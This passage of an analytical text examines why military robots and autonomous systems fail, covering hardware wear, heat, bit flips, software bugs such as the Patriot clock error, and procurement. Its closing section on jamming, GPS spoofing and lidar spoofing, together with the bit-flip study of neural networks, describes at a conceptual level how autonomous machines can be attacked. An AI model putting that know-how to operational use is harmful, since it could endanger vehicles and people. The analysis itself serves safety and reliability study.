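| Chance events, such as a stone strike | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wear | 3 | 0.0003 | 0.03 | 3 |

A weak solder joint or a badly seated plug tends to fail early, and the units that survive are mostly sound. Manufacturers therefore run electronics for some hours before delivery to find the bad units. Hardware faults in the 96-robot fleet loosely fit this pattern, because the nine incidents involved only six robots, whereas chance alone would have spread them over eight or nine. The remedy for parts that wear is to replace them before their failure rate climbs. Replacing a part that fails only by chance has no benefit and may do harm, because the new part can be defective, as the replacement vane on the Lion Air 737 MAX was.

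Wear is also easy to miss in a trial. Among gears with the values in the last row, 0.1 per cent fail in their first 100 hours, but 24 per cent of those that reach 900 hours fail in the next 100. An army that tests a new robot for 100 hours will see almost none of these failures. If it bought the whole fleet at once, the gears will all start failing much more often in the same season.

### Gears, connectors and motors

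Gear teeth often break by fatigue. A tooth bends slightly each time it carries a load. If the steel contains an impurity, or the cutting tool left a scratch, stress concentrates there and a small crack opens. Each further load lengthens the crack until the remaining metal can no longer carry the force and the tooth snaps. The robot may work normally for months before this happens, and a visual check of the gearbox's casing would not reveal the crack.

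Gears wear down even if they do not break, and this leaves slack between the teeth. Many robots measure an arm's position with a sensor on the motor's shaft, ahead of the gears. With half a degree of slack, the sensor can show the commanded angle while the arm points half a degree to one side. On a gun mount, that is an error of almost 0.9 metres at a range of 100 metres, and it triggers no alarm. A second sensor on the output side of the gears would detect the error.

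Faults in connectors and solder joints are among the hardest for mechanics to trace. Vibration rubs a connector's metal contacts together, which wears off their plating and leaves a film of oxide. The connection then breaks for a few thousandths of a second when the robot hits a bump. A circuit board and its components expand by different amounts as they warm up, which strains the solder joints between them, and after enough heating and cooling a joint cracks. The crack may open only when the board is hot, so a robot that fails in the desert at noon can pass every test in a cool workshop that evening.

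The main threat to a motor is the heat in its own windings, which rises with the square of the current. If a steep slope doubles the force the motor must supply, the current roughly doubles and the heating quadruples. Heat ages the insulation on the wire, and according to a rule of thumb, every additional 10°C halves the insulation's life. Once the insulation fails between two turns of wire, the current short-circuits between them, the motor loses force, and the damaged spot gets even hotter. To prevent this, many motor controllers cut the power when the motor gets too hot, which can leave the robot stranded on the slope.

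### Heat at Fort Irwin

Computers also have to shed heat, and without active cooling they can do so only while they are hotter than the air around them. As an approximation,

chip temperature = air temperature + power × thermal resistance

where thermal resistance is the number of degrees by which each watt raises the chip above the air. Take a drone's computer that uses 30 watts in a sealed housing with a resistance of 1.2 degrees per watt. It runs 36 degrees above the air, so at 56 degrees Celsius on a mild day and at 79 on a day of 43 degrees. If sunlight on the housing adds the equivalent of 10 watts, the chip reaches 91. Onboard AI makes this worse. SAE International's *Managing Thermal Reliability at the Edge* (2025) compares a modern drone to a flying data centre, with all of its computing packed into a confined airframe.

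Most processors slow down as they approach their temperature limit, to avoid damage. On the unmanned truck described earlier, that might cut ten loops a second to four, so that the truck travels 2.5 metres per loop instead of one. Every part still works, but the truck will not reduce its speed to match unless it has been designed to monitor its loop time.

In July 2026 the US Army used much of its newest equipment in Project Convergence Capstone 6, a ten-day mock battle at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert, where temperatures came close to 43°C. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) gives the fullest first-hand account. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett, who flew Anduril's Bolt-M attack drone, found that it overheated if it flew too long and that he had to keep it moving while he searched for targets. Anduril had given the soldiers a "cheat sheet" for overheating. The company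 acknowledged the problem and promised changes to procedures, software and cooling hardware.

Some Starlink satellite terminals on the ground overheated too and passed less data until soldiers draped wet T-shirts over the antennas, according to Breaking Defense's *Wet tees on Starlink* (2026). The Wall Street Journal, in a report summarised by the Azerbaijani news agency Report in *WSJ* (2026), added that servers overheated and that drone batteries ran down and would not recharge. The heat probably triggered a safety cutoff in the batteries. Charging a hot lithium-ion cell damages it, so the electronics in many battery packs block charging above about 45°C, and a black case in the desert sun soon gets hotter than that.

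These accounts are good evidence of how the equipment fails, but they don't show how often, because nobody has published how many drones overheated or in how many flying hours. The manufacturers also have a fair objection. The Army kept them out of the training area, and a spokesman for Teledyne, which makes another of the drones, said operators had received very little training, which made it hard to tell a malfunction from a mistake. Bennett flew the Bolt-M to less than half its advertised range, partly because soldiers had to share the airspace with other aircraft. The Perimeter 8, a hybrid-electric drone with water cooling, worked by day and by night.

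Brigadier General Shane Taylor, who manages the Army's command networks, told Breaking Defense that the Army should consider soldiers' improvisations, such as the wet T-shirts, before spending "quadruple the cost" on hardened equipment. This is sensible for a terminal with a crew next to it, but not for an autonomous machine meant to work where there are no soldiers to cool it. Heat was already a known problem. By 2023, soldiers in the campaign against Islamic State had asked for a way to cool their sensor payloads, and DSIAC (2025), a US military digest, later announced an updated cooling shroud for them.

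Batteries limited the drones even without overheating. On the first day, one team of scouts hauled 11 batteries and their drone's case up to an observation post. This exhausted them, and they took only two batteries from then on. In an earlier battle at Fort Irwin, battery limits, radio interference and trouble generating power left a unit with four drones in the air instead of 42, according to DroneXL (2026). The outlet regards this as a problem of logistics, not technology, but either kind of problem leaves a commander with fewer drones than planned. It also notes that 18 soldiers with those four drones supplied nearly half of all mortar targeting over eight days.

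### Flipped bits

Electronic faults can also change a stored number without damaging the chip. A memory chip stores each bit, a 0 or a 1, as a tiny electrical state. When cosmic rays hit the atmosphere, they produce showers of neutrons. Occasionally a neutron strikes an atom in the chip, and the collision releases a burst of charge that turns a 0 into a 1. The chip will store the next value correctly, but the program continues to use the wrong one. These errors are rare at ground level and hundreds of times more frequent at the altitude of an airliner.

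The harm from a bit flip depends on which bit changes. Computers commonly store a fraction in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the number's size, and 23 for its digits. If the number is 0.5, flipping the last bit changes it by about 0.00000006, flipping the sign bit makes it −0.5, and flipping the top bit of the exponent makes it about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down with the autopilot engaged. The crew diverted to Tampa, and at least 15 people went to hospital. Four weeks later, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued an emergency directive that, based on a preliminary assessment, identified a malfunction in one of the computers that move the elevators and ailerons as a possible contributing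 factor. Airlines had to correct about 6,000 aircraft, most of them before their next passenger flight.

Most of the aircraft needed only a return to an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours. Neither the radiation nor the chips had changed, which suggests that the newer version was worse at catching or containing a corrupted value. The sun's role is less certain. Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, pointed out that solar activity was unremarkable that day and thought a cosmic ray from outside the solar system was more likely.

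The standard protection against flipped bits in memory is to store a few extra check bits with each block of data. A common scheme adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which is enough to correct any single flipped bit and detect any two. It does not protect the calculations the processor performs on that data.

### Processors that miscalculate

Some processors miscalculate only for certain inputs because of a manufacturing defect or ageing. In 2021 engineers at Facebook described a processor that had caused files to go missing from a database. One of its cores (the units that do the calculating) computed the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156, although it correctly computed 142 for 1.1 to the power of 52. The software used such results to calculate file sizes, so it treated the affected files as empty and skipped them without an error message. *Cores that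 don't count*, published the same year by Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google, reported a few such cores per several thousand machines.

A data centre can compare thousands of machines and withdraw the bad ones, but a robot may have only one processor for its perception software and nothing to compare it with. Google's rate also comes from servers in air-conditioned halls, so we can infer little from it about processors exposed to heat and vibration in a vehicle.

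Perception software usually relies on a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of stored numbers, or parameters, set by training. Such networks tolerate small changes to many parameters, but a single flipped bit can change one parameter enough to sharply reduce accuracy. In *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), Sanghyun Hong and colleagues flipped single bits in the parameters of 19 trained image-recognition networks and measured how many images each network still classified correctly. Most of the networks had at least one parameter in which a single flipped bit cut accuracy by over 90 per cent. The researchers estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of all parameters could cause a loss of more than 10 per cent in the same way.

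The researchers were studying sabotage, so they looked for the most damaging bit to flip, but a cosmic ray strikes bits at random. If only the top exponent bit of each vulnerable parameter is dangerous, which is roughly what the arithmetic above would predict, a random flip has about a 1.4 per cent chance of doing such damage. That is low for a single robot. But the damage lasts until somebody reloads the network, and it can go unnoticed because the network still returns a label and a score for every image. Regularly comparing the stored parameters with a known checksum would reveal the change, as would a simple test for absurdly large values.

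### A gun in South Africa and three robots in Iraq

In December 2008, Lin and colleagues wrote that recent "high-profile failures of semi-autonomous systems" might foreshadow problems with more advanced ones. Two cases from that time still come up in arguments about armed robots. There is little evidence that the machines in either case turned on their own side, though people usually cite them as examples of that.

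On 12 October 2007, at the Lohatlha training ground in South Africa, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during an exercise, killing nine soldiers and wounding more than ten others. A fire-control computer can aim this type of gun, and within days the South African technology site ITWeb asked whether software had caused the deaths, while the American magazine Wired wrote of a "robot cannon". An army spokesman said that the gun seemed to have jammed before it opened fire, and that the army assumed a mechanical problem. In January 2008 the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, announced that the military's inquiry had attributed the accident to an undetected mechanical failure.

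The military was investigating its own gun and its own maintenance, so its findings should be treated with some caution. Still, no official finding supports the idea that a computer picked out the soldiers as targets. On the official account, this was a hardware failure, like a broken gear or connector, and better target-recognition software would not have saved the nine soldiers who died.

The second case is SWORDS, a tracked bomb-disposal robot with a mounted machine gun. An operator drove and fired it by remote control, so it was hardly autonomous. The US Army sent three to Iraq, where they never fired a shot, and in April 2008 news spread that it had withdrawn them. A few days later Kevin Fahey, the Army official responsible for ground-force programmes, told a robotics conference that the gun had once started moving "when it was not intended to move", but had never opened fire unexpectedly.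 According to a 2008 article in the magazine Strange Horizons, Popular Mechanics published his remarks and websites soon claimed that robots had turned their guns on American troops.

The manufacturer, Foster-Miller, called this an urban legend. It said that the robots were still in Iraq and denied that any had moved without a command, there or elsewhere, during the period in question. But it confirmed three "minor movement issues" during development in the United States some years earlier. Their reported causes were a loose wire, a broken solder joint and a motor that had shut down to avoid overheating. Fahey may have been referring to one of these incidents. Nobody has produced evidence that a SWORDS robot aimed at soldiers in Iraq.

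The Army was also cautious because earlier versions had sometimes carried out radio commands as much as eight seconds late. Engineers changed the robots to ignore any command that did not arrive immediately and added a switch to shut them down. Foster-Miller conceded that some technical issues remained but did not name them.

The three development faults are more instructive than the legend. A loose wire could move a gun if it carried the signal that reports the gun's position, because the motor could keep turning to correct an error that did not exist. An overheated motor can move the gun by stopping. If it was holding up a heavy barrel, the barrel sinks, and if it was driving one of two tracks, the other track swings the whole robot round. In none of these cases does software decide to aim at someone, so Arkin's ethical governor would have had nothing to check.

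## Software bugs

A bug is a mistake in a program's code or design. Software does not wear out with use as a gear does, and a bug is in the machine from the day the software is installed. It can have no effect for years because the machine never meets the conditions that trigger it. For example, a calculation may go wrong only after a counter passes a certain value, or when two messages arrive in an unusual order.

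The conditions that trigger a software bug often first arise in the field, where people run machines for longer and load them differently than the developers expected. Taylor, Boubin and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Study on Software Bugs in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* that drone firmware can contain bugs whose symptoms appear only in flight. *Avis* (2021) examines 215 bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, two open-source drone autopilots. Some appeared under default settings and others only under special ones. In one group, a sensor failed and the autopilot then mishandled the loss. The most serious bugs made the drone crash or fly away.

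### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery guarding the nearby air base did not fire at the missile. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time. Its report, *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), is the main source for what follows.

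After the Patriot's radar first detects an object, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. The radar then processes only echoes from the range gate, a limited area around that point. The computer confirms the object as a Scud if it appears inside the gate, but the system loses the target if the gate is in the wrong place.

The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, so it stood at 36,000 after an hour. To make a prediction, the computer had to convert this count into seconds, in effect by multiplying it by 0.1. But one tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. With 23 of them available for the fraction, cutting off the remaining digits gives

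838,860 / 8,388,608 = 0.0999999046

Each tenth of a second was therefore about 0.000000095 seconds too short. GAO does not show this binary arithmetic, but the results match the clock errors in its table. The last column below scales the 20 per cent shift that Israeli users measured after eight hours in proportion to running time.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
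|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

When the gate shifts by 50 per cent, the target lies outside it and the Patriot cannot track it. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The distances in the table imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the gate would shift by about 575 metres after 100 hours, still far too much for the Patriot to track the target.

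The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in SIAM News in 1992 that programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to some parts of the software but missed others, so the computer was subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one. With the same conversion throughout, a steady clock error should have largely cancelled out in the subtraction, because both times would have been wrong by almost the same amount.

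The bug had been harmless in the role the Army bought the Patriot for. The designers expected it to defend Europe against aircraft flying at up to 1,500 miles per hour, and to move after a few hours at each site so the enemy could not find it. After five hours the clock would be off by 0.017 seconds, in which an aircraft at that speed travels about 12 metres. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in one place to guard airfields and ports, and their targets flew two and a half times as fast.

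The Army's Patriot Project Office received the Israeli data showing the 20 per cent shift on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. Officials could have calculated the 20-hour limit from the data by simple proportion, but they did not. They assumed that other users did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They released corrected software on 16 February, and five days later they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, without saying how long that was. The correction reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) describes Army documents dating its arrival in Saudi Arabia to 24 February, so it may have spent its last two days travelling within the country.

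Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock to zero, but nobody had told the crew how often to do it.

### What the bug studies count

Few bugs are investigated the way the Dhahran one was, so researchers study ordinary bugs in open-source projects, whose developers discuss and correct their mistakes in public. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines the Robot Operating System (ROS), a popular framework for building robots from ready-made software components. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) covers two self-driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware. *An Exploratory Study of Autopilot Software Bugs in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) covers two drone autopilots, PX4 and ArduPilot.

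| Study | How the researchers chose the bugs | Bugs analysed | Main counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Keyword search of 1,402 closed bugs in ten projects, which found 364 interaction bugs; random third of these | 121 | 83 between software components, 18 with hardware, 20 with the surroundings |
| Garcia and colleagues | Keyword search of accepted code changes, then labelling by two researchers each | 499 (243 in Apollo, 256 in Autoware) | 13 root causes, 20 symptoms, 18 affected components |
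| Wang and colleagues | Closed reports that developers had labelled as bugs and fixed | 569 (201 in PX4, 368 in ArduPilot) | 168 specific to drones, with eight root causes |

These numbers show what kinds of mistakes developers make, but they don't measure how often robots fail. None of the studies divides its bugs by operating hours, and all three leave out undiscovered bugs. The 499 self-driving bugs include wrong instructions in manuals and errors that prevent the software from being built, neither of which would endanger a pedestrian. They also include some duplicates, and removing these reduces the Autoware total from 256 to 211.

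Of the three studies, the drone study best shows how code and machine fail to match. PX4 alone has 1,306 limits on values such as speed and angle. In one case, a developer forgot to apply the speed limit after the last step of a calculation, and the drone flew away. In another, PX4 allowed a fixed-wing aircraft's throttle to go negative, which could make it crash. A third bug arose because two landing settings had almost the same name. Developers needed more than a week to fix 25 of PX4's 65 drone-specific bugs, and 22 of those 25 involved hardware.

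### Why bugs sit between components

ROS developers call each program in a robot's software a node, and most nodes exchange data through named channels called topics. Suppose the lidar's node publishes its readings on a topic called "laser_scan", while the mapping node listens to one called "scan". Both nodes can pass all their tests, yet the mapping node never receives a reading. ROS does not treat this as an error, because it allows topics with no messages. Wrong names, missing connections and similar mistakes in linking nodes caused 23 of the 121 bugs that Chen and colleagues analysed.

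The number of possible connections between software components grows faster than the number of components. Ten components can form 45 pairs, and forty can form 780. Most pairs never exchange data, but each pair that does depends on assumptions about names, units and timing that may not be written down.

Timing bugs are especially hard to detect. In one ROS navigation program, the software freed the memory holding the old map when a new one arrived. If a laser scan arrived at the wrong moment, another part of the program tried to read the freed memory, and the program crashed. If that moment lasts ten millionths of a second, scans arrive ten times a second and a new map comes every ten seconds, the crash would happen about once in 10,000 maps, or once every 28 hours. A developer who tests the robot for an hour would probably not see it, but a fleet of 100 robots running at once would have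 a crash about every 17 minutes.

Two components can also exchange a value correctly but interpret it differently. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) reports that PX4 reads one field of a mission command in two ways, so switching on an exit option can also require the drone to turn to a particular heading. In another PX4 bug, the code converted a sensor's pressure reading before its temperature reading, although the pressure conversion used a result from the temperature conversion. The two lines of code had no variable in common, so their order seemed not to matter, and a developer discovered the dependency only by reading the sensor's data sheet.

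The 364 such bugs that Chen and colleagues found make up 26 per cent of the 1,402 closed bugs. The true share could be higher, because a keyword search misses some, or lower under a narrower definition, because the researchers count robots that plan badly around obstacles as interaction bugs. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a study by Tang and colleagues of 235 bugs in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The largest group, at 31 per cent, concerned the interface between openpilot and different models of car. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) covers 1,331 bug fixes in Apollo and Autoware, two self-driving systems, and finds corrections to the flow of data across many different symptoms. Bugs at the boundaries therefore seem to be a large minority.

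Software bugs can have serious consequences because a crashed program does not necessarily stop the machine. Chen and colleagues could determine the effects of 86 bugs. The most common effect was a software crash, which 27 bugs caused, while another seven kept the robot from ending an action properly. One robot kept driving at its last commanded speed after an error that the program did not handle. In another case, pressing "cancel" crashed the control program, so the robot kept moving even after it hit an obstacle.

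### When the code is right and the answer is wrong

The openpilot study counted errors of the system's neural network as a separate class. This distinction is useful because a network can make errors even when the program has no bug in the usual sense. For example, a robot truck's camera network might label a man lying in the road as a sack because its training data included thousands of pedestrians but hardly any lying down. The truck would have failed even though the computer did every multiplication correctly and the code was exactly what the programmers meant to write.

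The two problems need different repairs. A programmer can fix a bug like the Patriot's by changing the calculation, and anyone can then check the result for any running time. GAO did so by repeating the key calculations. To correct the network, engineers have to collect more pictures of people lying down and retrain it, which changes many of its parameters at once. The retrained network may recognise the man in the road but mislabel something it used to get right. No formula gives the correct label for every possible picture, so engineers can check the network only on examples.

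An ordinary bug can produce the same symptoms as poor training. Some cameras send each pixel's colours in the order red, green, blue, and others in reverse. If the network expects one order and receives the other, it may mislabel people however well it was trained, and swapping two values fixes it. Engineers should therefore rule out a bug before they retrain the network. Conventional code can also be hard to check. A drone told to fly from one point to another can take many acceptable paths, and Wang and colleagues found that autopilot developers rely heavily on experts to judge whether a flight was correct.

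### Recent military cases

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet that General Atomics is building to fly alongside the US Air Force's fighters, crashed shortly after take-off in California. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was destroyed. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), a safety review by the company and the Air Force traced the crash to an autopilot miscalculation for the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Technical authorities endorsed a software change, and flights resumed in May.

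In Trimble's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026), the company's president, David Alexander, described a new type of autopilot for hard manoeuvres. This "inversion" autopilot starts from the desired movement and uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to work backward to the control settings. If the model has the wrong weight or balance, the settings will be wrong too. General Atomics did not explain whether the autopilot received a wrong figure or calculated one itself.

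A hypothetical three-tonne aircraft has an autopilot that places the centre of gravity ten centimetres from its true position. In level flight the wings carry about 29,000 newtons, so the autopilot fails to allow for a turning force of about 2,900 newton-metres. If the aircraft's moment of inertia (its resistance to rotation) is 10,000 kilogram-metres squared, its nose would be swinging at about 17 degrees per second after one second. The gyroscopes would detect this and the autopilot could normally correct it, but an aircraft that has just taken off has little height in which to recover.

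Alexander said that the new autopilot had made only about 43 flights, compared with nearly 700,000 for the company's standard one. A bug that crashes one flight in a hundred has a 65 per cent chance of causing no crash in 43 flights.

The public record is much weaker for the 2025 accidents with US Navy drone boats. During a test off California that summer, one boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another boat hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained and verified videos of the collision, according to the version of its report in TRT World. Weeks earlier, a drone boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. The captain was rescued. Four people familiar with the matter described that accident to Reuters.

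The collision is therefore well established, but its cause is not. One anonymous source with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and third-party autonomy software. If so, the accidents were partly caused by interaction bugs like those found in ROS. The Navy and the boats' makers, Saronic and BlackSea, declined to comment. Two other sources said the Pentagon had paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

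In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen drone boats had failed in a separate Navy test that used software from Anduril, the maker of the Bolt-M. Anduril replied that test failures are a normal part of developing weapons. That may well be true, but it does not explain the failures, so the case adds little to the evidence on bugs.

### Ding's argument about procurement

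Scholars usually explain military accidents in one of two ways. According to normal accidents theory, some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect each other too quickly for people to intervene. Researchers who study high reliability organisations reply that the right culture can keep even dangerous technology safe, for instance when commanders defer to experienced operators and learn from small failures. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing*, objects that both approaches deal mainly with the period after a system enters service, when designers have already made most of the decisions that affect safety.

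Ding blames the waterfall model of software development, in which the military first fixes its requirements, a contractor then designs and builds the software, and soldiers or sailors try it only at the end. By then, changing the basic design is expensive. He argues that this process leads to accidents by producing confusing controls, leaving developers unaware of how people will use the system, and making known flaws too costly to correct.

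Ding's clearest example of the first is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. Aegis did not display how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to work it out by comparing readings. Matt Jaffe, an engineer on the project in the 1970s who had served in combat on ships with similar systems, told Ding that he had argued for such a display and ended up screaming at his boss about it. He also recalled that the Navy reviewed the written requirements in a single meeting of a few hours.

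Ding finds similar problems in the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 and in the 2017 collision of the USS John S. McCain, which killed ten sailors. The McCain's designers had replaced mechanical throttles with touch screens, and crews the Navy later surveyed overwhelmingly preferred the mechanical controls. Ding contrasts these cases with the Kabul airlift of 2021. The Air Force's own software team, Kessel Run, had developed the planning tool used in the airlift with constant feedback from users. When the tool struggled with the number of flights, the team fixed it within 12 hours.

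Ding acknowledges that all these accidents had several causes, and that Kabul was a single mission in which a software failure would have done less harm. He compares three accidents under rigid procurement with one success under flexible procurement, but includes no accident under flexible procurement. The cases from 2025 and 2026 help to fill this gap.

The Dhahran accident supports part of Ding's argument. The designers assumed that crews would move the Patriot every few hours, and closer contact with users might have shown them that this was no longer true. Ding is also right that the accident was not a mysterious product of complexity, since the Army understood the cause and had a correction ready. But it was not too late to change the software. The project office released the correction five days after receiving the Israeli data, and it modified the Patriot's software six times during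 the conflict.

Ding is less convincing when he claims that a better organisational culture could not have prevented the deaths. American commanders refused to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared an unexpected shutdown, whereas the Israelis attached them and found the drift. The project office could have told crews to restart the computer every few hours, and an organisation that took small failures seriously would probably have done so. Ding writes that the Army did not give the software upgrade priority, while the officials GAO interviewed blamed the time needed to arrange wartime transport. Either way, a message specifying how often to restart would have arrived sooner than the tape carrying the upgrade.

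The YFQ-42A shows both the limits and the benefits of flexible procurement. Operators could hardly have warned the designers about a miscalculated centre of gravity, since this is an engineering error and not something they would learn from using the aircraft. But the bug came to light in a test of an uncrewed prototype, and the aircraft was flying again within seven weeks. In Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*, Colonel Timothy Helfrich of the Air Force described this as accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. Helfrich and General Atomics both have an interest in presenting the crash as useful, but the reasoning is sound as long as the tests keep people out of danger.

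The drone boats did not meet that condition. A Pentagon spokesperson described the programme's tests as "competitive and iterative", with operators and industry working together, which is close to what Ding recommends, but a boat captain still ended up in the water. If the anonymous account is correct, software from different companies failed to communicate, which normal accidents theory would explain at least as well as Ding's theory. Early trials with users can expose such a bug while it is still easy to fix, but participants are at risk from it until it is fixed.

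## Jamming, spoofing and deceptive inputs

An enemy can make a machine with working hardware and correct code fail by blocking its incoming signals with noise (jamming) or sending it false ones (spoofing). Both work from a distance and leave the software unchanged.

### Why jamming is easier to notice than spoofing

A radio receiver can pick out a signal only if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise around it, and a jammer adds noise. Radio power falls with the square of distance. For transmitters with similar antennas and a clear path to the receiver,

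jamming / signal = (P_J / P_S) × (d_S / d_J)²

where P_J and P_S are the powers of the jammer and the genuine transmitter, and d_J and d_S are their distances from the receiver. If the operator is 10 kilometres from a drone and a jammer of equal power is 1 kilometre from it, the jamming arrives 100 times stronger than the operator's commands. An attack drone flies away from its operator and toward the enemy, so the ratio gets worse throughout the flight. The operator is most likely to lose control shortly before the drone reaches its target.

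Satellite navigation is even easier to jam. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, so a jammer 20 kilometres from the drone is a thousand times closer, and at the same transmitting power its signal arrives a million times stronger.

A computer can usually detect jamming within seconds, because the receiver stops delivering positions or the operator's messages stop arriving. The machine can then switch to its inertial sensors, turn back, land or hold fire. A successfully spoofed receiver keeps delivering plausible positions, so nothing triggers these responses. However, clumsy spoofing can be detected because it makes the position jump, and weak jamming may be missed because it only makes the position less accurate.

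### The Texas experiment of 2012

The US military encrypts its GPS signals, but civil GPS signals follow a published format and in 2012 carried no proof of origin. In testimony to Congress that July, Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, compared civil signals to Monopoly money because they had a detailed structure but no protection against counterfeiting (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Using Unmanned Aerial Systems Within the Homeland*, hearing record, 2013).

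A month earlier, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security, his group had used counterfeit signals to take over a drone at White Sands Missile Range. The target was the university's own Hornet Mini, an unmodified helicopter about 1.5 metres long, of a type that police forces used. It hovered 15 to 18 metres above the desert, 620 metres from a transmitter on a hilltop (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012, *Drone Hack*).

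The false signals at first matched the real ones to within metres at the helicopter's antenna. They were stronger, so the receiver followed them, and its reported position did not jump. The team then altered the signals so that the receiver showed the helicopter climbing. The autopilot descended to correct for the false climb, and a safety pilot had to take over about three metres above the ground.

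The receiver had a standard check for bad signals. A receiver has to work out four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, and each satellite provides one measurement. With eight satellites, it has four measurements to spare and can test whether all eight agree on one position. A single faulty signal is inconsistent with the rest, and the receiver discards it. The Texas transmitter imitated a whole set of satellites whose signals agreed on the false position, so the check found no outlier.

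The helicopter also had an altimeter that nobody had interfered with, but such a sensor gives little protection if the navigation filter gives it little weight. The helicopter's filter ignored the satellite receiver's height, but it used the receiver's vertical speed to predict the next height and then corrected the prediction with the altimeter. Suppose such a filter updates ten times a second and each time closes 2 per cent of the gap between its estimate and the altimeter reading. A false climb of two metres per second raises the estimate by 0.2 metres per update. The altimeter's correction matches that only when the gap reaches 10 metres, so the aircraft can settle 10 metres below the height its operator ordered.

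The experiment worked outdoors, over a real distance and on a complete aircraft, but only for short periods. Shepard and colleagues point out that spoofing breaks the autopilot's feedback loop, so the attacker has to do the autopilot's job, which requires knowing the drone's true position to within metres at every moment. They write that fine control is difficult, though making a drone crash is not. They estimated that more than 100 university researchers could build a similar device in a year. A cheap signal simulator could also disrupt a drone's navigation, though it could not take over a receiver as smoothly.

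### Iran and the RQ-170

In December 2011, six months before the test, Iran captured an RQ-170, an American stealth drone on a CIA surveillance mission, with only minor damage to its underside. An Iranian engineer claimed in an interview that Iran had jammed the drone's control links, which put it on autopilot, then fed it false coordinates that made it land in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction.

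Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims "highly questionable", because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals. Some experts have suggested that Iran could have jammed those signals and spoofed the civil ones, if the drone was designed to fall back on civil GPS. Nobody has shown publicly that it was.

The Texas test made the claim more plausible in principle, but it involved a civil helicopter that the attackers owned and could watch. Landing an unfamiliar jet nearly intact would take much finer control. The capture is beyond dispute, but the only evidence for the method is the engineer's account.

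### False lidar echoes

Lidar can also give a vehicle a false position. Many self-driving systems locate themselves by scan matching, in which software shifts the latest lidar scan across a stored map until the two fit. An attacker who fires laser pulses into the lidar adds false points to the scan, which moves the best fit.

In the simplest version, the best fit is the average of the positions that all the points indicate. On a bare, straight road, perhaps only 100 points fix the car's position along it. If 50 false points all indicate a position 12 metres too far ahead, the estimate moves by 50 × 12 / 150, or 4 metres. In a street where 1,000 points fix the position, the same 50 false points would move the estimate by less than 0.6 metres.

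*SLAMSpoof* (2025) uses a vulnerability score to find the places where a lidar spoofing attack works best. In real-world experiments with ground vehicles, it caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in all three common positioning algorithms tested. Earlier methods often failed indoors and in cities, where the software has more features to match. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) report much better success in these settings, using false points whose shape and timing exploit the way the software matches scans.

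A false reading does not always cause a crash. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, describes the conditions under which one does. If an attacker hides an object from the lidar, a collision follows when the lidar dominates the sensor fusion, the attack continues with little interruption, and the object is close and moving. A car that also gives weight to its camera or radar may still brake.

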